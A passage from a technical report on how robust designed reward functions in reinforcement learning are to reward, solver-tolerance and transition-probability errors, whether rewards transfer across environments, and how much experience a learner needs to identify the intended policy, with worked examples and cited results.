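and the solver looks for the largest h. The distances are known numbers, so this is still a linear program. A designer who doesn't want to calculate any distances can use a cruder rule. Each policy makes 20 discounted visits in all at γ = 0.95, so two visitation vectors are never more than 40 apart, and errors below gap/40 are always safe. For a gap of 0.0095 that is about 0.00024.

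When there are several acceptable policies, the strict version of the task requires them to tie exactly, and any error can break the tie if their visitation vectors differ. The looser version tolerates more error, because Bob still picks an acceptable policy as long as every acceptable policy has a higher value than every fringe policy.

Wu and colleagues study the same problem in terms of a "leader" who adds rewards to influence a "follower". In one example, the follower can walk to a goal worth 3, or to a goal worth 2 through a square where the leader may place a reward of up to 1. With the full reward in place, both routes are worth 3, and the leader gets a payoff of 1 if the follower chooses the route through the square. If the follower values the added reward at only 0.99, that route is worth 2.99, so the follower takes the other one and the leader gets nothing. A small error can therefore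 eliminate the leader's entire payoff, because it can make the follower switch routes.

Their remedy is to choose a reward in the interior of the region where the desired response is optimal. They define its margin c as the largest error it can absorb in any direction, totaled over all the adjustable rewards (h above limits each reward separately). They prove that the leader still gets the best possible payoff when the total error is below c. In the example, a leader with a budget of 1.5 could place all of it on the square and still get the best payoff if the follower undervalued that reward by less than 0.5. An interior reward exists whenever, with ties going the leader's way, the leader can get the best payoff without spending the whole budget.

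### Solver tolerance

The solver that runs the linear program also introduces errors. Computers store most numbers with about 16 significant digits, so solvers accept a constraint as satisfied if the violation is small enough. The default tolerance is 10⁻⁶ in Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver (*Tolerances and User-Scaling*), and in FICO's commercial solver (*FEASTOL*). In HiGHS, the default is 10⁻⁷ (*Feasibility and optimality*), and users can lower it to 10⁻¹⁰ (*List of options*).

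Each fringe constraint requires a margin of at least ε. If the solver reports ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷ but has checked the constraints only to within 10⁻⁶, the true margin could be −5 × 10⁻⁷, which would give the unacceptable policy the higher value. The XOR task has no valid reward function, so its exact ε is zero. But the algorithm of Abel and colleagues accepts any positive ε, so it would output a reward function for this task if the solver returned 10⁻⁹.

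Gurobi's manual describes a "gray zone" of slightly infeasible solutions that the solver may accept. One example requires x to be at most 0 and at least 10⁻¹⁰. No number satisfies both conditions, but x = 0 satisfies them within the tolerance. The manual says a model can therefore be found feasible on one run and infeasible on another, although this is very unlikely for well-posed problems. It recommends tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ and solving again.

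Margins this small can arise in ordinary long tasks. If the agent first reaches a decision after 350 steps, its arrival weight is 0.95³⁵⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. The gap cannot exceed 40 times that, which is below Gurobi's default tolerance. Gurobi also treats any coefficient smaller than 10⁻¹³ as zero. A decision that comes up once, 600 steps in, has a coefficient of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so Gurobi drops it from the program and will find no reward even if one exists.

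The solver's tolerances are absolute, so multiplying all rewards by 1,000 multiplies ε by 1,000 but leaves the tolerance unchanged. This helps until floating-point precision becomes the limit. A more reliable check is to use the returned rewards to compute the value of every acceptable and fringe policy in exact fractions. If the smallest margin is positive and the acceptable policies tie exactly, the reward realizes the task, regardless of how the solver found it.

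### Rewards with only a few possible values

Sometimes the reward can take only a few values, such as 0 for failure and 1 for success. Rounding the linear program's solution to the nearest allowed value then introduces a reward error. If the allowed values are evenly spaced, rounding changes each reward by at most half the spacing, so the ranking stays the same whenever half the spacing is below the reward tolerance. Meeting this condition with a tolerance of 0.00995 takes about a hundred levels between −1 and 1. With only the values −1 and 1, rounding can change a reward by as much as 1, and few reward functions can tolerate an error that large.

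A designer with only two reward values may therefore have to search for the right combination, and Abel and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard in one version of the problem. In that version, the designer must assign a reward of 0 or 1 for entering each state so that the rewards satisfy a list of requirements of the form "this policy must beat that one". Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an environment with a single decision. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Some clauses require at least one of three variables to be true, and the others require at least one of three to be false.

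Each action leads at random to one of several end states. One requirement fixes the rewards of two reference end states at 0 and 1. Each variable has two more end states, one for "true" and one for "false", and an action that leads to each of them half the time. This action must be strictly between the 0 and 1 references in value, so exactly one of its two end states has a reward of 1. For a clause that requires x, y or z to be true, another action leads with equal probability to the three "true" states. It must be better than the 0 reference, so at least one of the three has a reward of 1. Other clauses work similarly. A suitable reward exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and no known method solves all such puzzles efficiently.

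If fractional rewards are allowed, the problem is no longer hard, because a reward of 0.5 in all the variables' end states meets every requirement. The proof covers orderings of policies, which are more general than sets of acceptable policies, so it does not show that the problem is equally hard for those sets.

### Errors in the transition probabilities

For each state and action, the model has a row of probabilities, one for each possible next state. Let d be the largest L1 distance between a row of the designer's model and the corresponding true row. If the chance of success is 0.51 in the model but actually 0.50, the chance of failure is also off by 0.01, so the distance is 0.02.

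To see how much such errors can change the value of one fixed policy, let the agent move according to the model for the first t steps and according to the true probabilities from then on. Raising t by one changes a single move. That change shifts at most d/2 of the probability from some next states to others. No two states differ in value by more than 2/(1 − γ), so the expected loss is at most d/(1 − γ), discounted by γᵗ⁺¹. Adding up these losses over all t gives

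|value in the model − true value| ≤ γ · d / (1 − γ)²

This is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration. In the worst case the errors favour one policy and count against the other, so two policies are certain to keep their order when

gap > 2 · γ · d / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.95 the right-hand side is 760d, so a gap of 0.0095 guarantees safety only if d is below 0.0095 / 760, or about 0.0000125. A designer would have to know the probabilities of every two-outcome transition to within about 0.000006.

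Reward errors have a milder effect than transition errors. An error of h in every reward changes a policy's value by at most h/(1 − γ), which is 20h at this discount factor, while a row error of d can change it by 380d. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise reports that the effect of transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and that reward error is not severe in comparison.

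One might hope that a better proof would give a more generous limit. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the best possible bound on the error in a single policy's value. They point out that the usual proof lets the same share of probability go astray at every step, as though none had gone astray before, so that over a long horizon more than all of it can end up in the wrong place. They track how much of the two probability distributions still overlaps after each step. With rewards between −1 and 1 and no reward error, their bound is

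2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − d/2))

The new bound improves on the old one when errors are large. At γ = 0.95 and d = 0.1, the old bound is 38, nearly the whole range of possible values, and the new one is about 19.5. For small errors the two agree, and Lobel and Parr show that the old bound is the best linear approximation there. With a gap of 0.0095, the new bound still allows an error of only about 0.0000125. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to improve simulator training instead of looking for tighter versions of the lemma.

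### The exact tolerance in particular environments

Some environments are as fragile as the guarantee allows. In LONG WAIT, the start state offers two actions, and both nearly always leave the agent where it is. At each step, action a has a 5,000 in 100 million chance of leading to permanent success and a 3,750 in 100 million chance of leading to permanent failure. Action b swaps these probabilities. The designer can reward only the outcomes, giving 1 per step after success and −1 per step after failure. Always choosing a is worth about 0.0047 and always choosing b about −0.0047, so the gap is again about 0.0095. If all four probabilities are really 4,375 in 100 million, the two actions tie, and any further error in the same direction reverses their order. At the tie, each action's row in the transition model is off by a total of 1,250 in 100 million, or 0.0000125.

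TWO ROUTES tolerates much larger errors than LONG WAIT. The order of its two routes reverses only when errors close the difference of 0.005 between their chances of success. If the error is split evenly, each chance has to move by 0.0025, which is a row error of 0.005, or 400 times the guaranteed limit. Two differences between the examples each account for a factor of 20. The agent in LONG WAIT risks the same error at about 20 discounted steps instead of once, and each outcome decides between values of 20 and −20 instead of rewards of 1 and −1.

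An error that occurs only once but has lasting consequences falls in between. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) study a learner that imitates an expert whose environment has different transition probabilities. For rewards between −1 and 1, they bound the learner's loss by γd/(1 − γ)², which they describe as tight. In their supporting example, the agent makes one risky move and then receives 1 or −1 per step forever. The loss there is γd/(1 − γ), or 19d at γ = 0.95, while the bound allows 380d. The example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to d, but its loss includes only one of the bound's two factors of 1/(1 − γ).

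In ALARM, a wrong alarm probability never reverses the order, because the gap of 1.9p stays positive for any alarm probability p above zero.

The identity that splits a margin into visits and a difference in action values gives a more useful test for cases like this. Only an error in the difference between action values can change the sign of the margin, because an error in the chance of reaching a state changes only the number of visits, which cannot be negative. By the same argument as before, transition errors change the difference in action values by at most 2γd/(1 − γ)². If every action gap exceeds this amount, the acceptable policy remains optimal from every state. The action gap in ALARM is 2, so its ranking is safe for row errors up to 2/760, or about 0.0026, wherever they occur. That is 210 times the limit based on the start-state gap. In TWO ROUTES the action gap is also 0.0095,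 so the test gives no improvement.

The table shows how large an error must be before the order can reverse in each environment. The reward errors affect only the rewards the designer can set, and the transition errors affect only the probabilities given in the descriptions.

| | ALARM | TWO ROUTES | THREE ROUTES | LONG WAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest start-state gap | 0.0095 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
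| Error in each reward | 1 | 1 | 0.00995 | 1 |
| Error in each row of transition probabilities | Never reverses | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0000125 |

### Building a reward from estimated transitions

So far we have considered whether a finished reward still works despite errors. In practice, errors in the model also affect which reward the program returns. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) analyses both effects together. The designer in this paper estimates the transition probabilities from sampled trajectories and looks for a reward, depending only on the state, that makes one desired policy optimal under the true probabilities.

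Each pair of a state and a rejected action has a vector F. Its entries are the expected discounted future visits to each state if the agent takes the desired action now, minus those visits if it takes the rejected action, assuming it follows the desired policy afterwards in both cases. The difference in value between the two actions is γ(F · R), so the desired policy is optimal exactly when F · R is at least zero for every F. Geometrically, each F is a point, and the designer needs a hyperplane through the origin with all the points on one side.

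Komanduru and Honorio sort all such problems into three regimes, according to where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the points:

- **Inside the hull.** Every hyperplane through the origin has points on both sides, so no reward makes the policy optimal.
- **On the boundary.** Some rewards make the policy optimal, but always in a tie with another policy.
- **Outside the hull.** Infinitely many rewards make the policy strictly optimal.

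The inside case needs a small correction because a constant reward makes every policy optimal in any environment. All the points lie in a hyperplane perpendicular to that reward, so "inside" must mean inside the hull as measured within the hyperplane, and the conclusion applies only to rewards that are not constant.

When the origin is on the boundary of the hull, the slightest estimation error can push it inside or outside, so no finite number of samples is enough. Komanduru and Honorio therefore assume that the origin is some distance outside the hull. They call a problem β-strictly separable if there is a reward R* whose absolute values sum to 1 and F · R* is at least β for every F. β resembles the action gap more than the start-state gap because it concerns single decisions. They limit the sum of the absolute rewards, whereas this report limits each reward separately. If β is the largest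 value that a problem with n states allows, then the largest achievable minimum of F · R with rewards between −1 and 1 is at least β and at most nβ.

Their method finds the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values such that F̂ · R is at least 1 for every estimated vector F̂. (They call it an L1-regularized support vector machine, after a standard method for separating two groups of points.) Suppose that no entry of any F̂ is off by more than η. The proof that the method works has two steps. First, F̂ · R* is at least β − η, so R*/(β − η) satisfies all the constraints, and the solution R̂ can have a sum of at most 1/(β − η). Second, replacing the estimates with the true vectors lowers each dot product by at most η times that sum. Hence

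F · R̂ ≥ 1 − η/(β − η)

The right-hand side is at least zero when η ≤ β/2. The factor of one half appears because the estimation error enters twice, once when the designer chooses the reward and once when the agent uses it.

At an error of exactly β/2, the guarantee is only that F · R̂ is not negative. The desired policy is optimal, but others may tie with it, which Alice would not accept. Any smaller error leaves a positive margin, which can be calculated from their more general theorem. For example, an error of at most β/3 preserves half of the required margin of 1.

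In TWO ROUTES, β is 0.005, and the β/2 condition allows row errors of 0.0025. The exact tolerance is only twice as large. The condition is far less pessimistic than the simulation lemma because it uses the error in F itself. To get from errors in the transition probabilities to errors in F, Komanduru and Honorio need a worst-case bound of their own, and the squared horizon returns. If no probability is off by more than x, no entry of F is off by more than

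2x · ((n − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)²

With five states, this is about 3.5x at γ = 0.1 and 3,840x at γ = 0.95.

From this they derive the number of samples that is enough to make the policy optimal with probability 1 − δ. For k actions it is

(64 / αβ²) · [((n − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)²]² · log(4nk/δ)

where every state must be reachable from the start in one step with probability at least α. Halving β quadruples the number. These are the samples that the designer needs to estimate the environment, and the trained agent's own need for experience is a separate matter. With five states, five actions, γ = 0.1, β = 0.0032, 95 percent confidence and the largest possible α of 0.2, the formula gives about 700 million samples. Raising γ to 0.95 with β unchanged multiplies that by more than a million.

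A designer usually doesn't know β in advance, but can check the reward afterwards. The second step of the proof shows that the reward is valid whenever the sum of its absolute values is below 1/η. If the method needs very large rewards to achieve a margin of 1, the true margin per unit of reward is small and the estimates may not be accurate enough.

Their experiments compared this method with the linear program of Ng and Russell on 30 random environments with five states and five actions and 30 with seven of each, all with γ = 0.1 and β ≈ 0.0032. Both methods received the same estimated transition probabilities. A trial counted as a success if the resulting reward made the desired policy optimal, or tied for optimal, under the true probabilities. The new method reached a success rate of 100 percent shortly after the theoretically sufficient number of samples. At that point, the Ng–Russell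 program had a much lower success rate and often failed to produce the desired policy.

A likely reason is that the Ng–Russell program maximizes a sum of margins, so it can leave the margin in one state at zero if that makes the margins elsewhere larger. A small estimation error then makes that margin negative. Komanduru and Honorio's method and Abel and colleagues' program both protect the smallest margin. The experiments therefore support maximizing the smallest margin, but only in small environments with a discount factor so low that the agent hardly looks beyond the next step.

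### A limit that no method can beat

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the 1/β² in the sample formula comes from the problem itself, not from a weakness in the method or its proof. They construct a family of environments with two actions. The desired action leads to every state with equal probability, and the other action's probabilities differ slightly in each environment. Each environment is paired with a reward that makes the desired policy optimal only in that environment, so choosing a correct reward amounts to identifying the environment.

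The smaller β is, the more alike the environments can be, and the less each sample helps to tell them apart. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong identification to the information in the data, to show that with fewer than about log n/(n²β²) samples every method fails at least half the time. At the largest β that the construction allows, this threshold becomes n log n.

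In both results, the number of samples grows as 1/β². For a fixed β, however, the sufficient number grows with n², while the necessary number shrinks with n². For seven states and β = 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 samples, while the 2019 formula gives more than a billion.

They also tested five methods, including their own, a Bayesian method and the Ng–Russell program, on the seven-state problems. When the number of samples was near or below the lower bound, all five succeeded in fewer than half of the trials. Success rates began to improve only with many more samples.

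## Does a reward that works in one environment work in another?

A start-state gap protects the ranking of policies against small errors in one environment's transition probabilities, but gives little assurance in an environment where the actions work differently. At γ = 0.95 the widest possible gap is 40, and even that gap guarantees the ranking in general only for errors of up to about 0.05 in each row of transition probabilities, whereas two rows can differ by as much as 2.

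### Two environments with opposite actions

Abel and colleagues construct two environments in which the same task needs opposite rewards. In both, either action from the start state leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. From then on, in the first environment, action a keeps the agent where it is and action b moves it to the other state. In the second environment, these effects are swapped. Alice wants the agent to take a in state 1 and b in state 2, and does not mind what it does at the start. She can reward states but not actions.

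In the first environment, the behaviour Alice wants takes Bob to state 1 and keeps him there. A reward of 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2 therefore realizes the task, with a start-state gap of 18.05 at γ = 0.95. In the second environment, the same choices take him to state 2 and keep him there, so the opposite rewards realize the task, again with a gap of 18.05. Writing R(1) and R(2) for the two rewards, the margins over the closest rivals are

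first environment: 9.025 × (R(1) − R(2))

second environment: 9.025 × (R(2) − R(1))

They can't both be positive. If Alice builds her reward for the first environment but Bob learns in the second, his best policy is to take action b in state 1 and action a in state 2, and the behaviour she wanted ranks last.

The wide gap still helps. Suppose Bob is in the first environment, but at each step in states 1 and 2 there is some chance that the two actions swap effects. Alice's reward keeps working until that chance reaches one half, which is a row error of 1. The general guarantee for a gap of 18.05 only covers row errors up to about 0.024.

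The proof applies only to rewards that depend on the state alone. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on actions, but this pair of environments is not one of them. If Alice gives 1 for the action she wants and −1 for the other action in states 1 and 2, the gap is 19 in both environments.

Action-based rewards never conflict in this way if every policy visits every state in all the environments. The reward of 0 for approved actions and −1 for all others then realizes any realizable set in every environment, because this reward does not depend on the transition probabilities.

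Whether Alice's first reward works in the second environment also depends on what she wanted. If she chose the actions as a means of getting Bob to state 1, the reward still works, because Bob reaches state 1 there by taking the opposite actions. If she cared about the actions themselves, she should have rewarded them.

### One program for several environments

A designer who can list the environments the agent might face can design for all of them at once, as long as they share the same states and actions. Abel and colleagues do this by pooling the constraints of the separate linear programs. Environment i contributes the usual fringe constraints, with its own visitation vectors ρᵢ:

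ρᵢ(f) · X + ε ≤ ρᵢ(g) · X

Each environment also adds its own ties between the acceptable policies. All environments share one list of rewards X and one margin ε, so maximizing ε maximizes the smallest gap across the listed environments. The fringe depends only on the acceptable set, so doubling the number of environments doubles the number of constraints.

Let Gᵢ be the largest gap that any permitted reward achieves in environment i. The reward the program returns has a gap of at most Gᵢ in each environment i, so its worst-case gap is at most the smallest Gᵢ. Adding an environment can never raise the best worst-case gap, and it can leave that gap far below every Gᵢ. In the opposite-action pair, for example, both Gᵢ are 18.05, but the pooled program's best worst-case gap is 0.

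Suppose the designer in TWO ROUTES can reward only outcomes and knows that route A is better than route B, but not by how much. Route B succeeds with probability 0.500, and route A with probability either 0.501 or 0.510. The largest optimality gap a reward can produce is 0.0019 in the first case and 0.019 in the second. A reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure produces the largest gap in both cases, so the worst-case gap is 0.0019 and the bound is exact.

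Suppose instead that the designer doesn't know which route is more reliable. The success probabilities could be 0.505 for A and 0.500 for B, or the reverse, and the designer wants route A in both cases. Any reward that puts route A ahead in one environment puts it behind by the same amount in the other. A gap of 0.0095 is possible in each environment alone, but no single reward puts route A ahead in both.

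Rewarding the choice of route removes the conflict. A reward of 1 for choosing A and −1 for choosing B, with equal rewards for success and failure, gives a gap of 2 in both environments. This is the largest gap that can be guaranteed in both, slightly below the 2.0095 that each environment would allow by itself. But the agent will take route A even where B is more reliable.

If the designer instead wants whichever route is more reliable, the acceptable policy is A in one environment and B in the other, so the constraints should use a different reference policy for each environment. The pooled program is still linear, and rewarding success gives a gap of 0.0095 in both environments.

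The program's guarantee covers only the environments on the list, and the reward can fail even in an environment halfway between two of them. Suppose the intended action earns 0.1, while the alternative leads through two doors to a prize worth 1. The first door is always locked in one environment and the second is always locked in the other, so the alternative earns nothing in either. In the environment halfway between them, each door is open half the time. The agent then reaches the prize on a quarter of its attempts, so the alternative earns 0.25 on average, more than the intended action.

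### Rewards that agree until the environment changes

No suitable reward exists for the opposite-action pair. Ambiguity is a separate problem, in which a suitable reward exists but the original environment gives no way to tell it apart from unsuitable ones.

An agent starts in cell 0 of a ring of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9. A step right from cell 9 leads to cell 0, and a step left from cell 0 leads to cell 9. The designer wants the agent always to step right. Reward P gives 1 for a step right and −1 for a step left. Reward Q starts with P, adds 0.95 times the number of the cell that the step leads to in the ring, and subtracts the number of the cell it leaves.

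Over a whole run, Q's extra terms cancel. When the agent enters cell 7, it gains 0.95 × 7, and when it leaves one step later, it loses 7, which discounting reduces to 0.95 × 7. Only the start cell's number, 0, is left over, so every policy has the same value under both rewards. Dividing Q by 8 keeps its rewards between −1 and 1 and makes its start-state gap 1.6, compared with 12.9 for P.

Suppose the only change to the ring is a wall to the left of cell 0, so that an agent trying to step left from there stays in place. Under P, stepping right is still best. Under Q (before the division by 8), a step left from cell 0 earns 7.55. In the ring, the agent lost this gain when it returned from cell 9. With the wall, it can push left forever for a return of 151, compared with 20 for always stepping right. P and Q agreed about every policy in the ring, but changing a single transition gives them different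 optimal policies.

Adding terms that cancel in this way is called potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) studies it together with a second source of ambiguity, called S′-redistribution, which arises when rewards can depend on the next state. S′-redistribution raises the reward for one possible next state and lowers it for another, while keeping the expected reward of each action the same. This doesn't change any policy's value, because that value depends only on the expected rewards.

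Matching the true reward function in one environment puts almost no constraint on a reward function's expected rewards in a new one. For any choice of expected rewards for the actions whose transition probabilities change, some reward function has exactly those expected rewards in the new environment and matches the true one in the old environment. The proof uses two linear equations for each such action, one per environment, with the rewards for the possible next states as unknowns. The two equations always have a common solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

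In TWO ROUTES, for example, if route A succeeds with probability 0.505, rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure give it an expected reward of 0.01. Rewards of 100 and −102 also give 0.01. If the true probability is 0.500, the first pair gives 0 and the second gives −1.

This matters when an algorithm learns a reward from an expert's behaviour or other data, because it may settle on any reward that fits. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for the standard models of expert behaviour, even unlimited data cannot guarantee that the learned reward has the right optimal policies once the transition probabilities differ in a single state. They measure the error as a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1, and it can reach 1 however slight the difference in transition probabilities. The theorem about chosen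 expectations explains why. Two rewards can both fit the data, yet in the new environment one can give an affected action an enormous bonus and the other an enormous penalty, which outweigh everything else.

They prove the same for a change of discount factor, provided the agent's actions have some effect on where it goes. The problem here is potential shaping. Suppose the learned reward contains shaping terms that cancel at γ = 0.95, and one state has a potential of 100. At γ = 0.96 the terms leave a penalty of 1 each time the agent enters that state, and at γ = 0.94 they leave a bonus of 1.

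### What carries over to a constructed reward

The theorems of Skalse and colleagues concern rewards learned from data. A designer who uses the linear program has several advantages. They can see the finished reward and calculate its gap in any new environment they can describe. Limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 also helps, because it rules out rewards like 100 and −102 and ensures that a row error of d changes an action's expected immediate reward by at most d. If rewards depend only on the state and action, S′-redistribution disappears, as Skalse and colleagues note.

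But the ring shows that some ambiguity remains even under all these restrictions. Q depends only on the state and action, and dividing it by 8 brings it within the limits. It also realizes the task in the ring, so the algorithm's final test would accept it. A program that maximizes the gap would choose P over Q, but only because P has the larger gap in the ring, since none of the program's constraints involve the wall.

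When rewards can depend on the next state, the solver can also assign any reward within the limits to a transition that is impossible in the model but may occur in the real environment. This is because the reward for an impossible transition has a coefficient of zero in every constraint.

Pooling deals with these problems for any change the designer foresees. If the list includes both the ring and the walled ring, the program cannot return Q, while P keeps its gap of 12.9 in both environments. Data from several environments can similarly reduce ambiguity in reward learning, according to Skalse and colleagues.

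### When learned rewards do transfer

One way researchers have tried to make a learned reward safe to reuse is to let it depend only on the state. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a 2018 method by Justin Fu and colleagues, learns such a reward while training a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) analyses when this reward equals the true reward plus a constant. Adding a constant does not change which policies are optimal in any environment where the agent cannot end the episode early.

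They assume that the true reward also depends only on the state, and that the expert's behaviour reveals the value of each action up to an unknown number f(s) for each state. The learned reward r′ then differs from the true reward r by

r′(s) − r(s) = γ × (expected f at the next state) − f(s)

If f is the same in every state, the right-hand side is a constant and the reward transfers. Zhang and colleagues claim that, for discount factors near 1, this follows from a condition on P, the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the expert's policy. The condition is that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. They also prove that large random matrices satisfy this condition with high probability.

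However, the condition is not sufficient. In an environment with two states, where every action leads to either state with equal probability, the rank is 1, as required. But the expert's choices have no effect, so they give no evidence about which state has the higher reward. The proof goes wrong when it sets the left-hand side of the equation above to zero, which assumes the learned reward is already correct.

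Actions that lead to different places do help. Both rewards depend only on the state, so the expected f at the next state must be the same for every action. In the opposite-action pair, one action keeps the agent in state 1 and the other moves it to state 2, so f must be equal in those two states. An expert's behaviour in either environment therefore reveals the true difference in reward between the two states, and the learned reward works in the other environment too.

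Learned rewards have transferred better in experiments than the worst-case theorems might suggest. Zhang and colleagues tested five transfers: three between mazes with different layouts, and two from a simulated four-legged "ant" to a disabled version and to one with legs twice as long. They learned a reward in the first environment and used it to train a new policy in the second. At each stage they tried two standard training algorithms: PPO, which learns only from the current policy's experience, and SAC, which also reuses older experience. Over five random seeds, when they learned the reward with PPO and trained the new policy with SAC, the policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward in all five transfers. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, so transfer depended on the learning algorithm as well as on the environments.

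Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, learned a reward in a windless version of LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, and then used it to obtain a policy for a version with random wind. The policy generally landed well but failed in some cases. This is weaker evidence than the maze and ant tests because it consists of example landings, without success rates or a comparison with a policy trained on the true reward. Chen and colleagues learn the reward directly, and they argue that methods which infer it from learned action values transfer less well because those values already depend on the old environment's transitions.

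None of this contradicts the theorems, which show that some rewards consistent with the data will fail in a new environment, but not that a particular algorithm will choose one of them. The maze and ant tests also measure success by the true reward, which the agent earns by reaching a goal or running forwards in any way the new maze or body allows. If Alice's task is a particular policy, she cannot tell from a high score on such a test whether Bob follows it.

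## How much experience does a learner need to find the intended policy?

Even if Alice's reward suits the environment Bob meets, Bob knows neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities, so he has to find the best policy by trying actions and recording the rewards he receives. This experience is separate from any samples the designer needs to build the reward. ALARM and TWO ROUTES have the same start-state gap of 0.0095, but Bob needs about a hundred times as many episodes in TWO ROUTES as in ALARM.

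### Telling two noisy options apart

Suppose Bob tries each of two options n times and prefers the one with the higher average reward. The true mean rewards differ by Δ, and each option's individual rewards have a standard deviation of σ. Averaging n rewards reduces the variance from σ² to σ²/n. The two averages are independent, so their difference has a variance of 2σ²/n, the sum of their variances, and a standard deviation of σ√(2/n).

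For large n, this difference is close to normally distributed around Δ, and Bob ranks the options correctly if it comes out positive. A normal variable lies above the point 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 95 percent of the time. Bob therefore has a 95 percent chance of being right when

Δ = 1.645 × σ√(2/n)

which gives

n = 2 × 1.645² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 5.4 × σ²/Δ²

The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number of trials. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 doesn't help, because it multiplies σ by 100 as well.

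In TWO ROUTES, with rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure, route A earns 0.01 on average and route B earns 0, before discounting. The standard deviation is almost exactly 1. For a 95 percent chance of ranking the routes correctly, the law gives about 54,000 trials of each, or 108,000 episodes in all. Discounting doesn't change this number, because it multiplies both Δ and σ by 0.95. After only 1,000 trials of each, route A has the better record 59 percent of the time. For a 99 percent chance of a correct ranking, Bob needs twice as many trials as for 95 percent.

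These figures apply when somebody has used the size of the gap to tell Bob when to stop. A learner who doesn't know the gap has to continue until the data rule out every possibility under which his answer would be wrong. The hardest possibility to rule out is a tie. With two options, the hardest tie lies between their true success probabilities, here at 0.5025 for both routes. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) calculates how much experience a learner needs to rule it out when facing a single repeated choice, known as a bandit problem.

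Evidence against the tie is the logarithm of how many times more probable the observed outcomes are under the true probabilities than under the tie. Each episode on either route adds 0.0000125 units on average, so one unit takes 80,000 episodes. A learner who must be right 95 percent of the time, whatever the true probabilities, needs about 2.1 units, and so at least 170,000 episodes on average, however he divides them between the routes.

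### Rare decisions with large differences

In ALARM, the alarm goes off in one episode out of 200. If the rewards are noiseless, so that stopping always earns 1 and continuing always earns −1, Bob only has to try each action once, which takes two alarms. He has a 95 percent chance of getting at least two in 950 episodes, since the chance of none is just under 1 percent and the chance of exactly one is about 4 percent.

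Noise changes this figure less than one might expect. If the rewards in the alarm state have a standard deviation of 1, the inverse-square law gives 5.4/2² = 1.35 trials of each action, which Bob has to round up to two. He therefore needs four alarms, and he has a 95 percent chance of getting them within about 1,550 episodes.

The number of episodes Bob needs also depends on more than the size of the gap. If the alarm becomes half as likely, the gap halves and Bob needs twice as many episodes. If the difference between the two routes' success probabilities halves, the gap also halves, but Bob needs four times as many. If the routes gave fixed rewards of 0.01 and 0, he would need only two episodes.

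For a single decision that both policies reach equally often, the start-state gap G is the number of discounted visits d multiplied by the action gap Δ. With noise of about 1, Bob needs on the order of 1/Δ² visits, and each visit takes about 1/d episodes. The number of episodes therefore grows as

1 / (d × Δ²) = 1 / (G × Δ)

The start-state gap alone does not determine the cost. Among problems with the same G, the expensive ones are those with a small action gap. The action gaps in ALARM and TWO ROUTES differ by a factor of about 210, so the formula predicts a similar ratio between their costs. (The counts above differ by less, partly because Bob can't make 1.35 trials.)

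### Identification in full environments

In a larger environment, Bob may need to learn about many states before he can compare policies. Most of the theory covers episodes of a fixed number of steps, H, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. Policy identification in this setting means exploring for as long as necessary and then naming a policy that is optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The reward Bob loses while exploring doesn't matter.

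Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, give a lower bound that extends the argument about ties. Call a Markov decision process a rival if no policy that is optimal in the true process is optimal in it. For each rival and each way of exploring, one can calculate the average evidence that an episode provides against the rival, by adding up the evidence from every reward and transition along the way. Bob chooses the exploration policy, and an imagined opponent answers with the rival that is hardest to exclude. Let Γ be the evidence per episode when Bob explores as well as possible. Then

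expected number of episodes ≥ (1/Γ) × log(1/(2.4δ))

Γ measures the distance, in terms of what Bob can observe, to the nearest process with different optimal policies. A process can be very close because its probabilities are nearly the same, or because it differs only in a state that Bob can hardly ever reach.

For TWO ROUTES, if Bob knows that only the outcomes carry reward, the nearest rivals are processes in which both routes succeed with a probability of about 0.5025 and B is slightly better, so Γ is 1/80,000, as in the bandit calculation. For ALARM with a noise of 1, the nearest rivals are processes in which stopping and continuing both earn about 0. Each alarm provides 0.5 units of evidence against them, and alarms occur in one episode out of 200, so Γ is 1/400. At 95 percent confidence, the lower bounds are 170,000 episodes for TWO ROUTES and 850 for ALARM. Bob doesn't need to estimate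 the alarm probability accurately, because changing it does not change which action is better.

Kone and Jamieson also provide an algorithm, PIPS, that matches the bound as δ approaches zero. After each episode, it finds the best policy for its current estimates. It then draws random decision processes consistent with the data until it finds one in which that policy is not optimal, and it explores where that process and the current estimates differ most. It stops when a large number of draws produces no such process. In experiments on three small environments, its biggest advantage over other algorithms came in one where the best first action rarely leads to the states that Bob needs to learn about.

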